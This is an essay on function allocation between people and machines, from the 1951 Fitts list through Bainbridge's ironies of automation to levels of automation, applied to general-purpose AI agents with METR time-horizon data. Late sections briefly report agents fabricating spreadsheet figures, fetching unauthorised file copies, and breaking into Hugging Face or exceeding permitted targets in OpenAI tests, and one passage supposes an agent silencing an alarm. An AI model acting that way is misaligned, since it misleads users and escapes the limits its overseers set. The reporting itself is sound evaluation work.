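# Function allocation between humans and machines as a precedent for general-purpose AI agents

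## What is function allocation, and what makes a person a general-purpose component?

Function allocation is the part of engineering design that decides which of a system's functions people will perform, which machines will perform, and which the two will share. Designers of power stations, aircraft and chemical plants make these decisions for every new system, and again whenever they modernise an old one. Advice on how to make them goes back at least to the Fitts list of 1951, eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

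After assigning a function to a person or a machine, engineers need grounds for confidence that it will be performed properly. If they assign it to a valve, they can write down what the valve must do and test it. Nobody can write a full specification for a person, so dangerous industries select their operators, train them, give them procedures and require a licence. General-purpose AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps towards a goal, now put engineers in a similar position. Agents can do some of what operators do, and nobody can write a full specification for them either. This section defines the terms needed to ask how far the same methods would work for agents.

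### Functions, requirements and elements

Most of the terms come from systems engineering, which deals with a whole system from conception to disposal. The current edition of its main international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), has no glossary entry for "function". By contrast, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to review the control rooms of proposed reactors, arranges functions in a hierarchy. The hierarchy starts with a goal, such as keeping the public safe, then moves down to high-level functions such as removing heat from the reactor, the processes and plant systems that achieve them, and finally single components. The purpose of one relief valve is therefore also a function. Engineers often state a safety function without naming any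 equipment or saying how much of the work people will do, which leaves open how to divide the work between people and machines.

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". Halligan (2015), an engineer at a training firm, objects in *Application Guidance on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2015*, a critique of the standard's previous edition, that a requirement is something that somebody requires, whether or not anyone has stated it. The objection matters for people, who spend much of their working day meeting requirements that nobody wrote down.

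A system element is a discrete part of a system that somebody can implement "to fulfill specified requirements", according to the 2015 standard's definition, which SEBoK's *System Element (glossary)*, an online systems engineering reference, reproduces. Verifying an element means checking it against its own written requirements. *Human Systems Engineering (Part 2)* (2019), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), quotes the standard's purpose for verification, which is to provide objective evidence that a system or system element fulfils what engineers specified for it. These slides draw on the 2015 edition of INCOSE's handbook, which a fifth edition has since replaced. Validation separately checks whether the whole system does its intended job in its real surroundings, so a valve can pass verification and still be wrong for the plant.

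Function allocation assigns a system's functions to its elements. In the NRC guidance, designers first break each function down into the actions it requires, then assign each action to personnel, automatic systems or a combination of the two. In a combination, people and machines may each do part of the function, the automation may act only when a person tells it to, or it may act alone except in situations the designers have defined in advance. Designers must record a technical basis for each choice. Reasons to automate include a very short response time, constant repetition and a need for great precision. If something has to happen within seconds of a pump tripping, for example, operators probably will not notice and react in time. Reasons to choose a person include a need for knowledge and judgment, and the wish to keep operators involved enough to understand the plant when they have to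 step in. Designers also consider cost and technical feasibility. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), a conference paper on revising the NRC guidance, still starts from the same definition of allocation.

### Is the person a part of the system?

Standards bodies have disagreed over whether people are part of a system. INCOSE's *Human Systems Engineering (Part 1)* (2019) collects half a century of definitions. A 1969 US military standard counted personnel among the things that make a system complete, and a 1994 successor described a system as an integrated composite of people, products and processes. Four years later, another American standard defined a system as an aggregation of products and left people out, while a rival standard from the same year included them. Under the 2008 edition of 15288, humans can be users outside a system and can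 also be elements within it, as operators.

The current edition still allows this. Its introduction lists humans among the possible system elements, along with hardware, software, data, procedures and materials. A note to the definition of "operator" adds that an individual operator, combined with knowledge, skills and procedures, can count as an element. Such an element is a person together with training and written instructions, which is already quite different from an off-the-shelf part.

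Where engineers draw a system's boundary affects who is responsible for its behaviour. In Halligan's example, a car maker usually draws the boundary around the technology and the operating instructions, leaving the driver outside. The maker thereby accepts responsibility for how the car behaves when the driver follows the instructions, but not when the driver ignores them. The car and driver together form a larger system, which human factors specialists tend to prefer. One argument for including the human, from slides hosted by the American defence industry association NDIA, is that designers are then more likely to consider human needs while they can still change the design.

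Function allocation requires a system boundary that includes people as well as machines, because a system does not perform functions assigned to something outside it.

### A leaking pipe

An invented example shows what follows from the choice of element. A plant has a pipe that carries a hazardous liquid. When the pipe leaks, a sensor raises an alarm, and a person or a machine must isolate the pipe within ten minutes of the alarm by closing a valve upstream of the leak. The function is to isolate the leaking pipe, and the ten-minute limit is part of the requirement.

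Suppose the designers choose an automatic valve. They can require it to start closing when the alarm signal arrives, shut fully within thirty seconds against the full pressure of the line, leak no more than a stated amount afterwards, and close by a spring if the power fails. They can check each requirement on a test bench. Because every valve in the batch is made from the same drawings, the buyer can learn something about the rest by testing a few. The list is short because the valve can do so little, but it covers only the conditions the engineers had in mind. If the alarm is false, the valve will cut off a healthy pipe unless somebody wrote a further requirement to prevent it.

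If the function goes to a person in the control room, that person has to notice the alarm, find the right procedure and close the valve from a panel. Designers can require that the operator know which valve isolates which pipe, which an examiner can test, and that the operator finish within ten minutes, which a supervisor can time in a drill. It is harder to decide how much credit (reduction in risk) a safety analysis should then give the action. But the drill does not cover an alarm that names the wrong pipe, or a case where closing the valve would cut off flow to a pump that cools something more critical. A good operator might rightly spend three of the ten minutes checking, though no requirement covers this. That judgment is a large part of the reason for having a person there, and the need for judgment is one of the NRC's own grounds for giving a function to people. Designers tend to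 give people the part of a function that is hardest to write down as requirements.

An AI agent in the same post would read the alarm and the sensor data, work out which pipe is leaking, and send a command to a motorised valve. Much of the system around the agent is conventional software, so engineers can write conventional requirements for it. For example, the interface shall accept commands for only twelve named valves, every command shall be logged, and the alarm shall pass to a person if the agent has sent nothing after six minutes. Engineers can verify all of this without knowing anything about the AI model. They can also run the agent through a thousand simulated leaks, many more than a human operator would complete, and count how often it closes the right valve in time. But they cannot specify how it should behave in every state of the plant that the simulator left out. If every real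 leak resembled the simulated ones, the automatic valve would do the job and be much easier to verify.

### Why no specification of a person is complete

A general-purpose component is a part of a system that can take on many functions, including some that nobody listed when the system was designed. People are the oldest example. The operator who isolates the pipe also watches the automatic systems, notices when one of them is degrading, and takes over by hand. The NRC guidance tells designers to count these duties as well as the primary ones. It also tells them to consider all of a person's functions together, because one that is reasonable on its own may interfere with the others, a problem that doesn't arise for a part with a single function, such as a valve.

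But the sum covers only the functions the designers thought of. The same operator will also improvise a repair, or realise that a contractor is about to cut into the wrong line. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a design as a specification of system elements and their relationships that is complete enough to build from. Employers don't build an operator from such a specification, but find a person who already has most of the relevant abilities, along with many others, and add to them.

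INCOSE attributes part of the difficulty to engineers, who know that operators belong to the system but often lack the expertise to specify human capabilities fully. Its handbook recommends bringing in specialists in human systems integration, the field concerned with fitting people and technology together. Specialists surely help with reach, eyesight, workload and the layout of displays, but the list of functions stays open-ended however expert the person compiling it is.

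American aviation law also lets pilots depart from its rules in an emergency, probably because its drafters expected emergencies that they could not list. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues from the ASTM committee on autonomy in aviation (AC377), points out that when an emergency requires immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from the rules and established procedures as far as the emergency demands, and must be able to explain the decision afterwards. Only the pilot in command has this authority; the airline does not.

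Computers are also general-purpose, and engineers have verified them in safety systems for decades. But a computer takes on a new function only when somebody writes a program for it, and that program is an element with its own requirements. A person can take on a new function when a colleague asks. An AI agent is similar, because its user describes the task in ordinary words and no engineer writes or reviews an implementation of that function before the agent attempts it. Like a person, the agent can perform a wide range of functions and has no complete specification, since its makers trained a model and then measured what it could do, rather than building its behaviour to a detailed design. Both can also act in unwanted ways that a component such as a valve cannot. For example, an operator, or an agent with access to the settings, could silence an alarm by changing the threshold that triggers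 it.

### Two kinds of assurance

In most other respects an AI agent is a product. A company makes it and a customer installs it, which puts it on the wrong side of a division that aviation has long relied on. Blanks and colleagues describe design assurance as safety gained through how a product is designed, built and tested, and operational assurance as safety gained through procedures for operating decisions and training for the people who carry them out. In their account, the manufacturer is responsible for the aircraft and obtains approval for it, with limitations. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the flights, works out how the aircraft fits its own business, writes the procedures and trains the crews. In the plant with the leaking pipe, the closing time of the automatic valve would fall under design assurance and the timed drill under operational assurance.

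When software makes the operating decisions, the white paper argues, some of what is now operational assurance will have to blend with design assurance. Its contributors, who come mostly from drone and aircraft companies and consultancies, with one from NASA, doubt that the existing standards for certifying aircraft software will carry over easily, because safety in operation depends so much on experience and on adapting to traffic and weather. They also point out that an airline can now respond to a safety concern by instructing its crews to change a procedure, but if the procedure is in the manufacturer's software, the change has to go back to the manufacturer and be released quickly as an update. The white paper is not based on data, and its contributors are not fully decided, since they also ask whether keeping the two kinds of assurance clearly separate might be the easier path to approval.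 Still, the division describes current practice well, and the agent in the control room falls on both sides of it. Its owner can rewrite its instructions overnight, as with a human crew, but the model that follows them comes from a developer, much as aircraft software comes from a manufacturer.

For people, operational assurance rests on four assurance routes, or ways of gaining justified confidence in an element. Selection means choosing, from the people who might do the work, those whose abilities, health and record suit it. Training means teaching those people the knowledge and skills their tasks demand and checking that they have acquired them. Procedures are written instructions that specify in advance what people will do, and in what order, in stated situations. Through licensing, an authority permits people to do stated activities under stated conditions, and it can limit or withdraw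 that permission.

Systems engineering already includes these routes. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration* counts personnel and training among the seven domains that the field usually covers, and INCOSE describes how analysts turn a task list into learning objectives and then into training. But each route was developed for people, and sometimes around specific facts about them. Blanks and colleagues give the example of an airline pilot, who must have shown a minimum sharpness of eyesight within the past six months, and ask what the equivalent would be for a system that does not use human sight.

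## What did the Fitts list claim, and do the criticisms of it hold?

The Fitts list is the best-known advice on whether to give a function to a person or a machine, a decision that comes before any questions of selection, training, procedures or licensing. It takes up half a page of a report on air traffic control that ten American psychologists finished in March 1951. Designers have used the list's eleven statements ever since, usually without the rest of the report, and researchers have criticised them for nearly as long.

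### A plan for research

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the Air Navigation Development Board, a US body that funded research and planned future equipment for guiding aircraft. Most of the report concerns displays, voice radio, the view from the cockpit and ways of testing whole systems. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it, and his nine co-authors came from five other universities and from Air Force laboratories. The group wrote the first draft in ten days in August 1950, then revised it three times with help from more than twenty-five outside experts. They declined to say who had written which chapter, so the name "Fitts list" gives the editor more credit than he claimed.

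Fitts and his colleagues compared people with machines because the board had to decide what to build. They observed that a decision to develop a machine usually implies an earlier judgment that a machine can do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person, and that planners had few rules for making that judgment.

Fitts's group imagined four ways to run future air traffic control. Control could be fully automatic, with people only building and maintaining the equipment. It could be automatic with people watching, ready to take over if a tube burned out or something unforeseen happened. Semi-automatic machinery could do most of the work while people handled certain critical functions that required judgment and planning. Or people could keep controlling the traffic themselves, with better displays, computers and communications. Fitts and his colleagues did not consider all four equally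 feasible or desirable, and they expected people to have intensive duties in air traffic control for many years. They intended the eleven statements to help planners choose among the four.

| People surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| detecting very small amounts of light or sound | reacting fast to a control signal, and exerting great force with smoothness and precision |
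| perceiving patterns of light or sound | doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when it is needed | reasoning deductively, which includes computing |
| reasoning inductively, from many cases to a general principle | doing many different things at once |
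| exercising judgment | |

The Fitts list limited its claims to "present-day" machines, meaning those of 1951. Some of its entries rested on measurement. Fitts and his colleagues reported that the human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. To support the claim that machines respond faster, they cited an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they could see only the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. An autopilot would respond much faster.

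Other entries rested on argument or common experience. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and no engineer had produced an instrument that versatile. A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, whereas people in problem-solving experiments try many. The authors held that judgment depends largely on memory, since an experienced controller who meets a new kind of emergency can draw on similar ones he has seen or heard about. They admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. They were also not wholly consistent about which abilities to list. The summary at the front of the report has twelve, six on each side, because it counts speed and power separately, and it lists "memory" where the chapter lists judgment.

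### What the authors warned about

Fitts and colleagues prefaced the list with the caveat that nobody could foresee what engineers would be able to build. They also said that planners would need much more specific information to work out the best division of labour. Several of their other warnings concern matters that the eleven statements leave out.

The report's most emphatic claim is that people are poor monitors. People who watch for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. Even an alert person cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without understanding the traffic picture at that moment and shortly before it. The report therefore advised great caution about designs in which people watch a complex automatic system and step in when it breaks down. It proposed instead that machines monitor people. Equipment could, for instance, prevent a controller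 from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The railways already did something similar, since people kept the trains moving while mainly automatic machines guarded against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute the claim about monitoring, and wrote in his foreword that research could settle it.

They also warned about loss of skill. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his ability to fly by hand. Equipment can also remove the chance to learn. Air route control centres had recently installed new flight progress boards, and in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore received little training on the job, and the authorities faced the prospect of setting up special schools to replace it. Automation does not eliminate human error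 either, because people still make mistakes in maintenance and calibration.

All of these points bear on function allocation, but the report puts training, skill, cost and maintenance under a heading for issues it did not deal with directly. Readers who look only at the half-page with the list will miss them, and most people seem to have encountered the list that way. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list but agrees with an earlier researcher's complaint that people cite the report far more often than they read it.

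### Does comparing people with machines lead to replacing them?

Jordan, writing in 1963, accepted every fact in the existing versions of the list but objected to the comparison itself. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe both in the same engineering terms, such as speed, force, error rate and storage. Once the designer has described a human function that way, an engineer can in principle build something that performs it more efficiently. So the comparison will eventually favor the machine, and a designer who follows it will end up designing people out of the system. Jordan thought designers should instead treat people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

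Jordan's alternative also depends on a comparison, because a designer cannot know that two things complement each other without knowing what each does well. De Winter and Dodou fairly describe Jordan's own contrast between flexible people and consistent machines as the Fitts list in reduced form. Jordan was right, though, that if performance at each separate function is the only test, functions will move from people to machines and few will move back, because engineers improve machines every year while people stay much the same. This is a good objection to using that test alone, but Fitts and colleagues did not use it alone. They also wanted human jobs to be active and intrinsically interesting so that the people doing them would stay alert, which is a reason to give someone a function even where a machine would be slightly better at it.

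James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, described a related paradox in 1987. He argued that a machine should perform any task designers can describe exactly, in mathematical terms, and that all other tasks require the ill-defined flexibility of a person. On this view the Fitts list is useless, because designers don't need it for the tasks they can describe and can't apply it to the rest.

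Reason's paradox confuses a description of what a function has to achieve with a description of how to achieve it. The task of saying whether a given car is yours is perfectly clear, but in 1951 nobody could have built a machine to do it, because nobody could say how people do it. An exact statement of a function is therefore not enough to automate it. An exact account of the method is not always necessary either, since engineers can now train a machine to recognise faces from examples. Whether a function should be automated is also a separate question from whether it can be. A company may leave a function with people because a machine would cost more than the product is worth, or because the public would not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge.

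Fitts had seen the paradox himself. In a 1962 paper, which de Winter and Dodou quote, he argued that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could presumably build a device to do the same or better. If engineers could not build a machine to match a person, he reasoned, this showed only how little psychologists yet knew. He also said that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". This was a substantial retreat, but unlike Jordan, Fitts still thought people and machines comparable. He gave up the idea that a list of their differences was worth much, since by his own argument the left column reflected the state of psychology in 1951.

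### Whether a designer can use it

Even if Fitts had been wrong about this and all eleven statements stayed true forever, a designer would still have trouble applying them to the leaking pipe. Machines react faster, which favors an automatic valve. But the alarm may be false or name the wrong pipe, and humans are better at judgment, which favors leaving the decision to a person. The list has no rule for deciding which of these two entries should count for more.

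Price raised a similar problem in a 1985 paper on function allocation. The list does not help with tasks that neither people nor machines do well, or with tasks that both do perfectly well. Hancock and Scallen argued in 1996 that designers never know enough to describe every task in the terms the list requires. Fuld concluded in 2000 that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method.

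This criticism is hard to answer if it is aimed at using the list as a procedure. De Winter and Dodou do not really try to answer it, replying instead that science exists to produce theories and that the list should count as one. They do cite a 1997 review that collected practitioners' opinions and found the Fitts list and its variants to be the most widely used technique for function allocation. That shows that designers find the list convenient, but opinions cannot show whether it helps them allocate functions better.

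De Winter and Dodou's complaint about the alternatives is more persuasive. Researchers have proposed flow charts, measures of mental workload, calculations of expected value and models from queueing theory. One such model, published in 2008, estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, then uses it to set the delay between messages that the car's equipment shows. That is an intricate calculation for one small decision, and they doubt that it would hold outside the laboratory, where many other things affect drivers. The methods that give definite answers tend to cover a single kind of decision, while the broad ones, like the list, leave the hard part to the designer. Probably no general method can avoid this, because the right allocation depends on facts about a particular plant, such as how often the alarm is false and what else the valve feeds. The NRC's requirement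 that designers record a technical basis for each choice makes sense for the same reason.

### The ironies of automation

A more damaging objection concerns what happens to people after the allocation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants where an automatic system runs normal operations and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate, whether or not people are good at it.

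One of the leftover tasks is manual control in an emergency. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic system may well control the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to respond at once to a failure cannot do.

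The other leftover task is monitoring. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The evidence came from Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, which Fitts and colleagues had also cited. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that the operator has to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than he does. When the two disagree, he has no good reason to trust his own view, so Bainbridge called the task impossible.

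In the plant with the leaking pipe, designers might install the automatic valve and keep an operator to catch the rare false alarm that would cut off a healthy pipe. By then, the operator will have seen the valve respond correctly for years and will have had little practice doubting it.

Bainbridge's argument matters most for systems that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically, so that nobody needs to take over. For the other systems she suggested remedies and acknowledged their limits. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also said that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until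 it can no longer be controlled. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her paper is short and reports no experiment, so it matters that others have found the same effects. *Driving automation*, whose authors expected similar problems in cars, drew on reviews of fatal aviation accidents in which automation had played a part. Investigators had identified boredom and inattention when pilots had too little to do, strain when they had too much, automation that behaved in ways the pilots did not expect, and overreliance on it. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify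 where the ironies persisted nearly thirty years after Bainbridge's paper. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger, and apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation. If they are right, two of the four assurance routes for people can make matters worse.

Bainbridge mentioned the list only briefly. Citing others, she wrote that it was no longer enough to assign people and machines the tasks each does best, because this leaves out how to keep the operator effective. Her argument supports a stronger conclusion. The list's claim that people surpass machines at judgment or improvisation is true of people who are in practice and know what is going on. If a machine does most of the work, the person left with the rest may lose that practice and awareness. Allocating functions by comparing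 abilities can therefore change those abilities, and a designer who considers the functions one by one will not notice this.

De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts and colleagues had said all this decades earlier. They have a fair case on skill loss, people's weakness at monitoring and the difficulty of taking over, which the 1951 chapter does cover. But the chapter does not mention that people are left with whatever designers could not automate, or that it may be impossible for them to check a machine that makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge's question about who notices a failed alarm also applies to the chapter's proposal to have machines monitor people. None of the chapter's warnings appear in the eleven statements, where they might have influenced designers who read nothing else.

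### Should designers stop asking who does what?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected all such lists. MABA-MABA, a later nickname for the Fitts list, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They criticized what they and others call the substitution myth, the idea that a designer can replace a person with a machine for one function without changing the rest of the work. They argued that automation transforms the work. People have to adapt their skills and routines to the new equipment, which gives them new strengths and weaknesses, often in ways that nobody anticipated. They concluded that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list, and that dividing up the work by who does what cannot bring progress. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation work well together.

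The first half of this argument is sound, and Bainbridge had already described much of how it happens. But Fitts and colleagues believed the myth less than Dekker and Woods suggest, since each of their four versions of air traffic control gives people a different kind of job. They expected, for instance, that if machinery did most of the work, researchers would have to study planning and judgment. The myth better describes how designers have used the list than what Fitts and colleagues believed.

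The advice to stop asking who does what is harder to accept. De Winter and Dodou report Lintern's reply that people who give up a concrete interest in function allocation can't expect engineers to take them seriously. Somebody has to buy the valve, write the operator's procedure and decide how many people work the night shift, and each of these settles who does what, whether or not anyone calls it function allocation. De Winter and Dodou add that theories about teamwork between people and machines do not explicitly settle whether to automate a given function, and are hard to test because no observation would clearly count against them. Sheridan, an engineer who had worked on human control of automatic systems since the 1970s, also complained that nobody had yet defined cooperation between people and machines in useful terms.

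Both sides can be right if designers treat an allocation as provisional. They divide the tasks between people and machines, watch how this changes the work of the people involved, and then reconsider the division. This takes more work than consulting a list once, and it is difficult when the equipment has already been ordered.

### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou's most ambitious defence of the list treats it as a theory of how designers allocate functions and judges it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their models. On the first, plausibility, they argue that the list captures the main regularity of automation, that a function goes to a machine when the machine does it better and otherwise stays with people. Critics complain that the list omits motivation, cost, culture and much else, but de Winter and Dodou think it is a mistake to expect a theory to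 include every variable. The second criterion, explanatory adequacy, is whether the theory is consistent and fits what scientists know. The eleven statements do not contradict each other, and they draw on the psychology of attention, memory and fatigue. Few would deny that the list meets the next two criteria, interpretability and simplicity.

The last two criteria are descriptive adequacy, which means fitting the observed facts, and generalisability, which means working for new cases. On the first, computers in real systems mostly collect data and run the routine controls, while operators diagnose faults, plan and decide, much as one would expect from the list. On the second, de Winter and Dodou thought the list, written in the time of vacuum tubes, still fitted aviation and other highly automated fields sixty years later. They conceded that some of the eleven statements were probably no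 longer valid, since by 2011 computers could beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces.

The argument that the list accurately describes how functions are allocated is weaker than it looks. If the list is as widely used as de Winter and Dodou say, some allocations match it because designers followed it. Bainbridge's account predicts the same pattern for a different reason. Designers who automated everything they could would leave diagnosis and planning to people even if people were bad at them. Observing that operators diagnose faults therefore can't settle which explanation is right. That would require looking at whether people or machines are given the functions that machines could perform but people perform better.

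The defence has a further drawback. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, considered as a theory, is meant to explain or predict decisions that designers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions. This answers Fuld's criticism by giving up the use that most designers had for the list. It also doesn't quite fit the purpose of Fitts and colleagues, who wanted research to supply principles on which planners could base their decisions and offered the list as a first attempt at these. The list is a good summary of what machines tended to do for much of the twentieth century, but it gives much less help to a designer with a pipe to protect. A system that can both improvise and compute fits neither column neatly.

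### Levels, stages and changes during operation

While critics argued about the 1951 list, other researchers questioned its assumption that each function goes wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation, which in its usual form has ten steps. At the bottom the computer gives no help. Further up it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and above that it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the top it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

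Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by separating four stages of a task, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For the leaking pipe, sensors could detect the leak on their own, software could work out which pipe is the likely source and recommend a valve, the operator could approve or reject the recommendation, and a motor could then close the valve. This breakdown is much more useful than asking whether a person or a machine should isolate the pipe. It also shows that a problem is likely to arise at the approval step. If the operator has ten minutes and the software is nearly always right, the operator may approve recommendations without checking them, and will then be monitoring in the way that Bainbridge and Fitts and colleagues warned about. Designers still need other grounds for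 choosing a level, because the scale itself provides none.

The other change was to let the allocation vary while the system is running. Rouse, an early advocate, recalled in 1994 that the idea came out of frustration with the list. In many situations either a person or a computer could do a task acceptably, so he saw no need to assign it permanently to one of them. A computer might take over some of the work when the operator is overloaded and hand it back when things are quiet. The two can also share a task over time, a strategy that *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) relates to Jordan's idea of complementarity. It also mentions designers who would not fully automate any individual task, so that the operator keeps an overall picture. Bainbridge's proposal for a period of hands-on control in each shift also varies the allocation over time,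 but its purpose is to preserve the operator's skill, even if the automatic controller would have done better during that period.

When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, a ground collision avoidance system can take control from the pilot, pull up and then give control back. This is close to what Fitts and colleagues had in mind when they suggested that machines should monitor people. The system works partly because its function is narrow and the condition for switching is clear. In the control room of a chemical plant, workload is harder to measure and the right moment to switch is less obvious. An operator who suddenly gets a function back also needs time to find out what has been happening. Designers who allow the allocation to change must therefore also choose whether the person or the machine decides when it changes.

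## Can a list of strengths decide what an AI agent should do?

Jordan described people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but inflexible. Designers could use this contrast as a rule, giving machines the functions that need the same action every time and people the functions likely to bring surprises. An AI agent does not fit the rule because it is flexible, like a person, but may do the same job properly on one attempt and badly on the next.

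*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the research nonprofit METR, gives an idea of how inconsistent agents are. METR ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it had the flexibility that Jordan credited to people, along with a good deal of their inconsistency.

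### The eleven statements in late 2026

Opinion about the list had begun to shift before general-purpose agents existed. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 people from 103 countries, recruited online, whether humans or machines were ahead on each of the eleven statements. Respondents put machines ahead on detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts and colleagues had given to people. De Winter and Hancock reported no such reversal for improvisation, inductive reasoning or judgment. They also found that the 1951 report had anticipated some of the disagreements. The survey recorded beliefs, though, and respondents could not have had general-purpose agents in mind.

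Of the six abilities that the list gave to people, detecting faint light or sound depends on the sensor and hardly at all on the AI model. Perceiving patterns does depend on the model, and progress there has been uneven. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave people and agents the same sixteen office tasks. One agent could not read scanned bills, which people found trivial, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (January 2026) estimated that agents could handle software tasks 40 to 100 times longer than the tasks they could do by looking at a screen. The gap may have narrowed since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

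Agents improvise, but sometimes in ways their users would not want. When one of Wang's agents had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, it found other copies on the web and used those. The reports were public, so this may have done no harm, but it would not have worked with private files. OpenAI tested for a more serious version of the problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released form, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

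A model's long-term memory holds far more general knowledge from training than any operator could learn. But METR compares the work its tasks require to that of a new hire, and notes that experienced staff rely on past conversations and unwritten knowledge of the system they work on. An operator may remember that a particular valve sticks in cold weather, which an agent will know only if somebody wrote it down and gave the agent access to the record.

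Machines have probably advanced most in inductive reasoning. On OpenAI's announcement page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, calls GPT-6 Astra a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve them. The evidence for better judgment is weaker. OpenAI says users can delegate with more confidence in the model's judgment, but much of its evidence concerns staying within bounds, and an agent could stay within its permissions and still isolate the wrong pipe. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cautioned that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

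The list gave machines five abilities, and agents do not have all of them. Agents finish whole tasks much faster than people, but they react slowly compared with an automatic valve. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task. Agents are also less suited to long routine work than an ordinary program. According to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps in a row only 36% of the time. When computing, Wang's agents sometimes misread what they were supposed to calculate, for example by grouping entries by date unasked. Temporary storage is easy, since a user can start a new session with nothing carried over. Agents can also do many things at once, because a user can run several copies, and METR (2026) says many software developers now do.

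An agent can make up for some of these weaknesses by using ordinary software. Wang's agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including graphic design. A designer could therefore assign each function to a human, to the agent, or to a conventional program that the agent writes and engineers check once before running it without the agent. For routine work the program will often be the best choice, because it has the consistency that the agent lacks.

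### Ability is not dependability

The list asks who is better at something, without saying how often the better one has to succeed. METR's time horizons make it possible to separate the two. METR times human experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent several times on each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. If p is the chance of success and t the human time, the curve is

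p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the agent should succeed four times in five. Neither figure measures how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

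Metavert took both figures for recent models from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. All the figures come from version 1.1 of the test suite, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
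| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
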